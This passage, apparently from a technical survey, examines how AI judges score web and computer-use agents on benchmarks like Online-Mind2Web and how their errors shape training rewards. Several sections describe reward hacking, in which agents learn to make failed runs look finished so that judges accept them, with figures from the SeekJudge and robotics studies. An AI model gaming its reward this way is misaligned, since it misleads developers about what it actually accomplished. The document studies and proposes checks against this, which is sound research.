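| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 26.0% |

WebJudge overstated every agent's success rate when it used GPT-4o and understated every agent's success rate when it used o4-mini. Readers who know that a result came from WebJudge, but not which model it used, therefore can't tell whether the published rate is too high or too low.

The o4-mini version was only 0.7 points off for SeeAct but 9 points off for Claude Computer Use 3.7, even though the published agreement rates imply almost identical error rates for both agents: a success recall of about 75% and a false-positive rate of about 10%. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out on SeeAct's runs, but Claude succeeded more often, which gave the judge more successes to miss and made wrong rejections outnumber wrong acceptances.

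WebJudge accepted about 17% of Operator's failures and 84% of its successes, which gave Operator an advantage over the other agents.

### How developers report Online-Mind2Web results now

Later agents fit the same pattern. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reports a success rate of 78.7% from human raters and 64.7% from WebJudge for the company's web agent. With SeeAct's error rates, the formula predicts a WebJudge score of about 61%. For an agent that completed 97% of the tasks, it predicts about 73%, so the judge is now least accurate for the best agents.

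Online-Mind2Web has separate rankings for human and automatic evaluation. Under the rules in OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, developers are instructed to run WebJudge on o4-mini and leave out the agent's final response. *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web* (Kohli, 2026) announced in July 2026 that the data company Careerflow would handle the human ratings. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, a submission needs both kinds of evaluation, and the developer pays $3,500 for human review of all 300 runs. Part of that fee goes to the research group behind the benchmark.

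The two highest human-rated scores that Careerflow lists are 97.67% for Hark Handoff and 97.3% for Yutori's Navigator n1.5, a difference of one task. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) gave the company's own initial score as 94.5%, before outside reviewers raised it. Yutori's *What's New* (2026) says the review consisted of three independent readings, extra checks on borderline cases and a final check by the benchmark's authors. The review changed the score by about eight tasks, so a one-task lead is weak evidence that Hark Handoff is better than Navigator n1.5.

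Other well-known scores come from different judges. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives 92.8% without naming a judge. Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* reports 97% for Browser Use's agent, scored by a judge the company built. Müller says it replaced WebJudge because agents now write code and extract data that never appears on screen, and a screenshot judge may mistake that data for fabrication.

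That is a good reason for a new judge, but the company also used its judge to guide the agent's development. An AI system revised the agent over many cycles and kept the changes that scored well. The team held back some tasks to check that the improvements carried over to new ones. This guards against an agent that has learned particular tasks, but the agent could still have learned what the judge accepts. Human ratings of the final runs would help show whether it had.

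Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard ranks human-rated, WebJudge and privately judged results together, with notes on how each was obtained. Readers who look only at the scores could easily assume they are comparable. Princeton's separate leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, has a top score of 42.33%, for SeeAct running on GPT-5. The judge is probably not the main reason this score is low, because the leaderboard mostly lists older models and its maintainers have stopped adding new ones.

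### When a new judge changes the ranking

If a judge had the same error rates for every agent and accepted successes more often than failures, it would rank the agents correctly, apart from chance. The gaps between their reported success rates would be smaller than the true gaps.

A judge's error rate differs between agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 37% of the failures by two weaker web agents to be successes, compared with 53% for a stronger agent. If both kinds of agent completed 30% of their tasks and the judge accepted 94% of the successes, the reported success rate would be 54% for the weaker kind and 65% for the stronger.

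The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. On Online-Mind2Web, human raters put Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% and Operator at 61.3%, but the WebJudge scores that Yutori lists are 57.3% for Gemini and 58.3% for Operator. The order of agents also changed with the scorer in the VisualWebArena runs that Lù and colleagues collected. People scored the GPT-4o agent above the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent, 35.9% to 28.3%. The benchmark's scripts scored Claude higher, 23.9% to 17.4%, and WebJudge, using GPT-4o as its model, scored both agents at 31.5%.

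On that collection, WebJudge with o4-mini had the highest precision of the judges that Xue and colleagues compared, at 82.0%. But because it rejected many successful runs, its success rates were still off by 10.5 points on average, slightly worse than the scripts' 9.8. A judge that is good at selecting successful runs for training may therefore be a poor choice for scoring a benchmark.

In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic of Browser Use had 11 models judge the same 104 finished runs. The success rate was 62.5% under the strictest judge and 83.7% under the most lenient. All 11 judges accepted 48 runs and rejected 9, and they disagreed on the other 47. People had also labelled these runs, but Zunic doesn't say which judge came closest to their labels.

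One disputed task was to open a recommended page on a website and report how many followers a top contributor had. The recommended pages required a login, so the agent used a public page instead and reported the number correctly. Five judges accepted the substitute and six did not. Developers could settle many such cases by writing down in advance whether a substitute counts.

Large differences between agents usually remain when the judge changes. All three versions of WebJudge scored Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 well above the other four agents, as people did, but ranked the other four differently. Those four were within 3 points of each other in the human ratings, and with 300 tasks, chance could move each score by about 5 points.

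Human ratings can also rank agents differently when the tasks change. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users set their own tasks and judged the results. They rated 52.3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs correct and 37.4% of Operator's, the reverse of their order on Online-Mind2Web.

### What a report should state

A published score should come with the judge's model and full prompt, since changing either can move the result by several points. It should also come with a description of what the judge read, including whether the judge saw the agent's final answer and any files the agent made. Zunic found that when a system cuts evidence to save space, a judge may treat a correct claim as an invented one.

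Andrade and colleagues argue for reporting success recall and fail recall separately instead of a single overall figure. Ideally, developers would measure both on runs by the agent they are scoring.

A human-checked sample from those runs also gives a better correction than the formula above. Let $p$ be the share of accepted runs that people confirm as successes, and $m$ the share of rejected runs that people find were successes after all. Then

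$$s = q\,p + (1-q)\,m$$

This works without error rates measured on another agent's runs, as long as people check a random sample of both accepted and rejected runs. Checking only accepted runs would miss the judge's wrong rejections.

This sample gives a more precise estimate when the judge is better. Suppose a developer has a large set of runs with a true success rate of 30%, and people check 50 runs the judge accepted and 50 it rejected. The estimated success rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points with the stricter of the two judges at the start of this section, and to within about 9 with the lenient one, which is no better than labelling 100 random runs without a judge.

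Results can also change when the same agent or judge is run again. Zunic ran GPT-5.5 five times on 106 tasks. It completed about 89 each time, but 40 of the tasks succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Judges' scores also vary between runs, though by very different amounts. WebJudge's scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point when Xue and colleagues repeated the evaluation three times. In Zunic's test, one judge's pass rates varied by 20 points over four runs that involved changing a setting that should have had no effect.

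Zunic's solution is to have the judge estimate what percentage of the task the agent delivered and take the median of three estimates. The average percentage varied by only half a point over the same four runs. But a stable score can be consistently too high, and an average of 80% could mean that every task was mostly done or that one in five failed completely. A developer who uses such a score should therefore also publish the success rate and the verdict on each task, so that others can check the disputed ones.

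## Judges as rewards for training agents

A developer can train an agent on a judge's verdicts in two ways. In filtered imitation, an agent attempts many tasks, the judge selects the runs it scores as successful, and a model learns to reproduce the actions in those runs. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks throughout training, each verdict serves as a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions in highly rewarded runs more likely. Both methods change the model's weights, so the judge's recurring mistakes can lead to recurring mistakes in the agent's behavior.

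### How many accepted runs are correct

Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of 1,000 runs. Andrade and colleagues measured 94% success recall and 55% fail recall for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those rates, the judge would accept 188 of the 200 successes and 360 of the 800 failures, so only 34% of the accepted runs would be correct. Sun and colleagues measured 91.1% success recall and 88.9% fail recall for Claude Opus 4.8, which would accept 182 successes and 89 failures, so 67% of the accepted runs would be correct.

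The calculation is simpler in odds, the number of correct runs for each incorrect one. With $s$, $r$ and $f$ as before, and $p$ for the judge's precision,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The lenient judge multiplies the odds by 2.1 and the stricter one by 8.2. A judge can reject many successes and still produce clean data if it accepts few failures. On the 106 web runs with outside labels, the Universal Verifier accepted 69% of the successes and 8% of the failures, a ratio of 8.6. Its data would be about as clean as Claude's, but a developer would need about a third more attempts to collect the same number of successes.

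The table shows the share of accepted runs that are correct for agents of different strength.

| Agent's true success rate | Lenient judge (94% and 55%) | Stricter judge (91.1% and 88.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 67% |
| 50% | 68% | 89% |
| 80% | 89% | 97% |

Collecting runs from a stronger agent can help as much as using a better judge. The benefit is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because judges miss more of a strong agent's failures.

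The share of collected runs that are correct also depends on how the developer samples them. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. If the developer repeats each task until the lenient judge accepts one run, half of the collected runs come from tasks the agent never completes, and only 29% of the collection is correct. If the developer instead attempts every task the same number of times and keeps all the accepted runs, 34% is correct.

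### What an agent can learn from a noisy reward

Several of the studies below use a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is called the advantage. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

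If the judge's errors depend only on whether a run truly succeeded, the average reward follows the earlier formula for a reported success rate, rearranged here:

$$E[R] = f + (r-f)\,s$$

The average reward is the true success rate $s$, scaled down and raised by a constant. It is $0.45 + 0.49s$ for the lenient judge and $0.11 + 0.80s$ for the stricter one. The constant cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. As long as $r$ is greater than $f$, an agent that succeeds more often earns more reward on average, so training still pushes it toward succeeding more often.

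The agent needs more attempts to get an equally reliable signal from an imperfect judge than from a perfect reward. The number of attempts grows with the inverse square of the correlation between verdict and outcome. At a true success rate of 20%, that correlation is about 0.39 for the lenient judge and 0.72 for the stricter one, so the agent would need roughly six times as many attempts with the lenient judge and twice as many with the stricter one.

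### When looking finished earns a reward

Judges don't accept all failures equally often, however. They accept more of those that look finished, so an agent can raise its average reward by changing how its failures look. For small changes,

$$\Delta E[R] \approx (r-f)\,\Delta s + (1-s)\,\Delta f$$

With the lenient judge, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time gains 0.49 points of average reward for each percentage point increase in its true success rate, and 0.80 points for each percentage point increase in the share of its failures that the judge accepts. The second figure equals the agent's failure rate, so weaker agents gain the most from making their failures look like successes.

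Suppose, for example, that 20% of an agent's runs succeed, 20% fail but look finished, and 60% fail visibly. The judge accepts 94% of the successes, 90% of the failures that look finished, and 30% of the visible failures. Its fail recall is 55%, the same as the lenient judge's. The agent learns to imitate the accepted runs perfectly, produces new runs, and trains again on the ones the judge accepts. The table compares this judge with one that accepts 45% of both kinds of failure.

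| Rounds of training | True success, appearance ignored | Judge's pass rate | True success, appearance matters | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 55% | 20% | 55% |
| 1 | 34% | 62% | 34% | 72% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% | 45% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 79% | 51% | 89% |

The judges' error rates on the original runs were identical, so testing a judge before training would not reveal the problem. The two agents are equally good after one round of training. After three rounds, the worse agent has the higher pass rate. About nine in ten of its remaining failures look finished, so the judge accepts its failures almost as often as its successes, and the agent will improve very slowly from then on.

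Under GRPO, false acceptances can have an especially large effect on tasks the agent can't yet do. If all 16 attempts at a task fail, a perfect reward gives them the same score, and the agent learns nothing from them. A judge that accepts 11% of failures, with independent errors, would accept at least one of the 16 about 85% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, that run's advantage is nearly 4, compared with 1 for an accepted run in a group where half pass. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a phone agent, points out that once a judge scores a run too highly, training keeps reinforcing the behaviour in it.

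### Training runs with two scores

Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its reward without doing more of what its developers wanted. Detecting it requires a second, independent score during training, which few studies of computer-use agents report. The most useful comparison comes from *SeekJudge*, which trained agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B for 75 steps in three desktop applications. The judge under test supplied the reward, and OSWorld's scripts scored the same runs separately.

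| Judge supplying the reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in scripts' pass rate | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | about 5 points | 2.9 points |

Judged by OSWorld's scripts, five-sixths of the improvement in CUAJudge's scores was not real. The scripts reject some successful runs, but this can't plausibly explain why the gap between the two scores grew by 25 points. When Cui and colleagues checked another agent's runs by hand, they found that only about 9% were successes the scripts had wrongly rejected.

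OS-Themis was hard to exploit, but the agent trained with it improved no more than the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis was strict, with a pass rate 16.9 points below the scripts' at the start of training and 13.9 points below at the end. A judge that rejects many real successes gives the agent few examples to learn from, so resisting reward hacking isn't enough to make a judge good for training. The agent trained with SeekJudge made almost twice as much real progress. These results are averages over only three applications, and the team that ran the test also designed SeekJudge.

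The team also ran the same training with the scripts as the reward. In that run the unconfirmed rise is zero by definition, because the scripts are both the reward and the check. Direct comparisons like this are rare because developers mostly use judges for tasks that have no scripts.

Reward hacking is better documented in robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot learning an assembly task collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as rewards for robots, the main reason was that the robot had learned to look as if it were making progress. Computer-use judges usually have more text to read than these models, but agents can game text too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop for improving an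 agent that finds defects. The pass rate for the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% when its wording came to match the judge's, but its precision in finding defects stayed the same.

### Do better judges train better agents?

In 2024, Pan and colleagues used a judge to choose runs for imitation. DigiRL, from the same year, trained phone agents by reinforcement learning with a judge that was given the instruction and the final screenshot. WebRL's judge was also given the list of actions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), WebRL also trained its judge on the agent's own recent runs so that the judge could keep up as the agent's behaviour changed. In 2025, ZeroGUI gave its judge the screenshots from every step but left out the agent's text, which might contain false claims. SEAgent used a model that scored individual steps.

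These systems differed in their agents and tasks, so their published results don't show which judge was best. Cui and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with several judges in turn. They used 6,000 generated desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each, and then tested the trained agents on OSWorld-Verified.

The untrained agent completed 22.4% of the test tasks, and training with any of the judges raised that rate. Training with judges that read many screenshots produced better agents than training with judges modelled on DigiRL and WebRL. ProRe, which inspects the machine, raised the success rate to 30.5%, and the team's own judge, VAGEN, raised it to 34.3%. Judges that were more accurate on recorded runs tended to produce better agents.

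Scripts scored the final test, so the agents can't have achieved these gains merely by learning to satisfy their judges. But each score could vary by about 5 points by chance, so the difference between VAGEN and ProRe is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't include an agent trained with script rewards, so we can't tell how much more the agent would have improved with a perfect judge.

The best judge, VAGEN, was also slow. Training required 96,000 verdicts. If VAGEN took as many steps per run as it did on OSWorld, it would have needed about 1.5 million model calls to produce them, and some of those calls would also have operated the machine.

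Wu and colleagues used a much simpler judge. Their web agent has separate models for planning, acting and memory, and they trained only the planner. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored each complete run several times, and the most common score became the reward for every planning step in that run. With a 7-billion-parameter planner, the average success rate rose from 27.4% to 35.1%.

The benefit was less clear with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose average rose only from 35.2% to 35.8%. Success rose on three of the four websites used in training but fell in four of the five categories of unfamiliar tasks. Some of these categories contain few tasks, so individual drops could be chance, but the overall result suggests that the planner learned behavior specific to the training sites. A weak judge and training on only 320 tasks could both contribute to this.

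In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, changing the judge raised the phone agent's success rate from 72.5% to 77.4%. The old judge could pass a run that met any one of several conditions. The new one checks each condition against a particular screenshot, requires all of them to hold, and judges every run five times. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* attributes the gain to measuring the same goal more accurately, and suggests that improving the judge can help more than tuning the training algorithm.

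That is plausible, but the new judge was also stricter. Judging a run five times reduces random errors but doesn't catch failed runs that the judge accepts every time. Requiring all the conditions to hold could catch some of those, and may account for most of the gain.

### Fara-1.5: three checks on each training run

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained a family of small web agents at Microsoft by filtered imitation. An agent built on GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and the team kept only the runs that passed three checks:

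1. **Correctness.** On live websites, the Universal Verifier had to give the run a process score of at least 0.8. On six simulated websites, the team compared the database before and after the run, and a model judged whether the task called for those changes and no others. If the task was a question, the team compared the answer with a stored one.
2. **Efficiency.** A second judge looked for loops and unnecessary actions, then rated the run from 1 to 5. The run needed at least a 4.
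3. **Asking the user.** A third judge identified the points where the agent should have stopped to ask for permission or missing information, such as before a purchase. It rejected any run that continued without approval.

The Universal Verifier also produces an outcome verdict, but the team filtered on the process score, so a run that properly reported a fully booked restaurant could enter the training data. This is reasonable for imitation, because the agent should copy that behaviour. The third check covers the opposite case, in which the agent books a table but submits the user's details without permission.

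The database comparison addresses two weaknesses of screenshot judges by showing what the website stored and listing any unrequested changes. Awadallah and colleagues report that it makes fewer labelling errors than the Universal Verifier, though they don't give figures. It works only where the developer controls the website. Runs from simulated sites made up about 13% of the training examples, compared with 60% from ordinary web tasks.

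The table compares the new 9-billion-parameter agent with its predecessor, Fara-7B, and with the GPT-5.4 agent it learned from.

| Test | Scored by | Fara-7B | Fara1.5-9B | GPT-5.4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | WebJudge | 34.1% | 63.4% | 83.4% |
| WebVoyager | The benchmark's GPT-4o judge | 73.5% | 86.6% | 93.4% |
| WebTailBench, process | Rubric judge from the Universal Verifier project | 48.8% | 64.5% | 79.6% |
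| WebTailBench, outcome | Rubric judge from the Universal Verifier project | 24.1% | 32.3% | 57.4% |
| New tasks on the simulated sites | Stored data and answers | 18.8% | 71.8% | 79.4% |

Training on simulated sites also improved the agent's performance on real ones. In a separate experiment, the team built copies of four websites, including GitHub and Allrecipes. Adding runs from these copies to a small training set raised success on the live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%.

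Filtered imitation worked, but these results don't show how much the checks contributed, because Fara-1.5 also had a newer base model, a stronger agent to imitate and new kinds of training tasks. Measuring the checks' effect would require training the same model on unfiltered runs, or leaving out one check at a time. The effect might be modest, because the GPT-5.4 agent already succeeded on about 83% of its Online-Mind2Web tasks, so its data would be fairly clean even with a lenient judge.

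### OS-Shepherd: a judge cheap enough for training

A modest reinforcement learning run of 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, requires 51,200 verdicts from the judge. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5, and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, an open model they trained as a judge.

To label the training data without people, the team had several strong judges assess each run, using different selections of screenshots. It kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of the runs passed this filter. The resulting training set has roughly 96,600 examples from 70,000 runs, and about 41% of the examples are failures. Each example includes the verdict and a judge's written reasoning, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

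In the first of two training stages, the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, learned to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts. It became much less lenient but still accepted many false successes.

For the second stage, the team collected about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that the model misjudged with its most likely answer but sometimes judged correctly when it answered several times. The team then trained the model on these runs with reinforcement learning, which could reinforce those occasional correct judgments. The model wrote eight judgments of each run. Each judgment earned a reward of 1 if it matched the agreed label, 0.1 if the verdict was wrong but correctly formatted, and nothing if it was badly formatted.

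The table gives success recall, then fail recall, on *OSReward* and on its 284 hard cases. The last two columns show what share of accepted runs would be correct at those rates if the agent succeeded 20% of the time.

| Judge | All runs | Hard cases | Correct data, at the rates for all runs | Correct data, at the hard-case rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 98.9%, 59.9% | 97.7%, 14.1% | 38% | 22% |
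| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6%, 86.0% | 66.3%, 57.6% | 61% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6%, 79.8% | 86.0%, 44.4% | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1%, 88.9% | 69.8%, 69.7% | 67% | 37% |

On the full collection, training made the small model a much better judge. On the hard cases, fail recall rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, but success recall fell by 31 points, so balanced accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%. Much of the change came from the model becoming stricter. Sun and colleagues say the second stage similarly changed the kind of errors the model made more than their number. Training a 35-billion-parameter model the same way raised balanced accuracy on the hard cases by another 2.4 points but brought no improvement on the full collection.

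The cost advantage is also smaller against cheaper general-purpose models. At the published prices, 51,200 verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $100. OS-Shepherd would produce somewhat cleaner data from ordinary runs, but on the hard cases the data would be equally clean and Gemini would keep more of the successes. Developers might still prefer OS-Shepherd because its weights are open, so they can run it on their own computers and keep it unchanged throughout a project.

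Even with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, nearly two-thirds of the data accepted from hard runs would be wrong. No judge in the table can reliably supply training data for tasks where most failures look like successes.

Filtering runs by agreement between judges can't remove the errors that all the judges share. If every judge accepts a failed run, it enters the training data as a success, and the second stage could then reward OS-Shepherd for accepting similar runs. The published counts suggest that each run in the training data received only about four verdicts, and four judges are more likely to share a mistake than a larger pool. The filter also discards disputed runs, the ones a new judge most needs to learn from.

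The study tests OS-Shepherd only as a judge of recorded runs and doesn't train an agent with it. OS-Shepherd's error rates suggest that it would be a useful reward, but an agent in training would produce new kinds of failure and repeat any that it marked as successes. A test like the one in *SeekJudge*, with scripts scoring the same training runs as the judge, would show how accurate OS-Shepherd remains during training.

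### When one judge both trains and scores an agent

If the same judge supplies the reward and the final score, failures the agent has learned to disguise are rewarded during training and then counted as successes in the final score. In the *SeekJudge* experiment, a developer who relied on CUAJudge for both would have reported a gain of about 30 points, when the gain measured by the scripts was about 5. Correcting the final score with error rates measured before training wouldn't help much, because training changes the kinds of failure the judge has to score.

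*Fara-1.5* is partly exposed to this problem. A rubric judge from the Universal Verifier project scores WebTailBench with the same 0.8 cut-off that the team used to filter the training data. The agent gained 15.7 points on process on WebTailBench but only 8.2 on outcome, which is consistent with it having learned to satisfy the rubric.

But the agent gained 29.3 points on Online-Mind2Web, where the judge was WebJudge, and 53 points on the simulated sites, which are scored from stored data. Those larger gains make it unlikely that the agent mainly learned to get passing verdicts from the Universal Verifier rather than to complete tasks. Filtered imitation also gave it less opportunity to learn this, because the GPT-5.4 agent that produced the runs it imitated was not learning from the verdicts.

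Developers can reduce the risk by keeping one judge out of training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, uses Qwen3-VL-235B only for evaluation. Choosing a judge from another company is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because strong judges often accept the same failures. An agent that has learned to mislead one judge may also mislead the next.

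Scripts or stored data are a better check where they exist, even if they cover only some of the tasks. Elsewhere, people can review a random sample of accepted runs at intervals during training. A sample of 50 runs would give the share of correct ones to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to detect a large drop in the judge's precision, but detecting a slow decline would require a larger sample.
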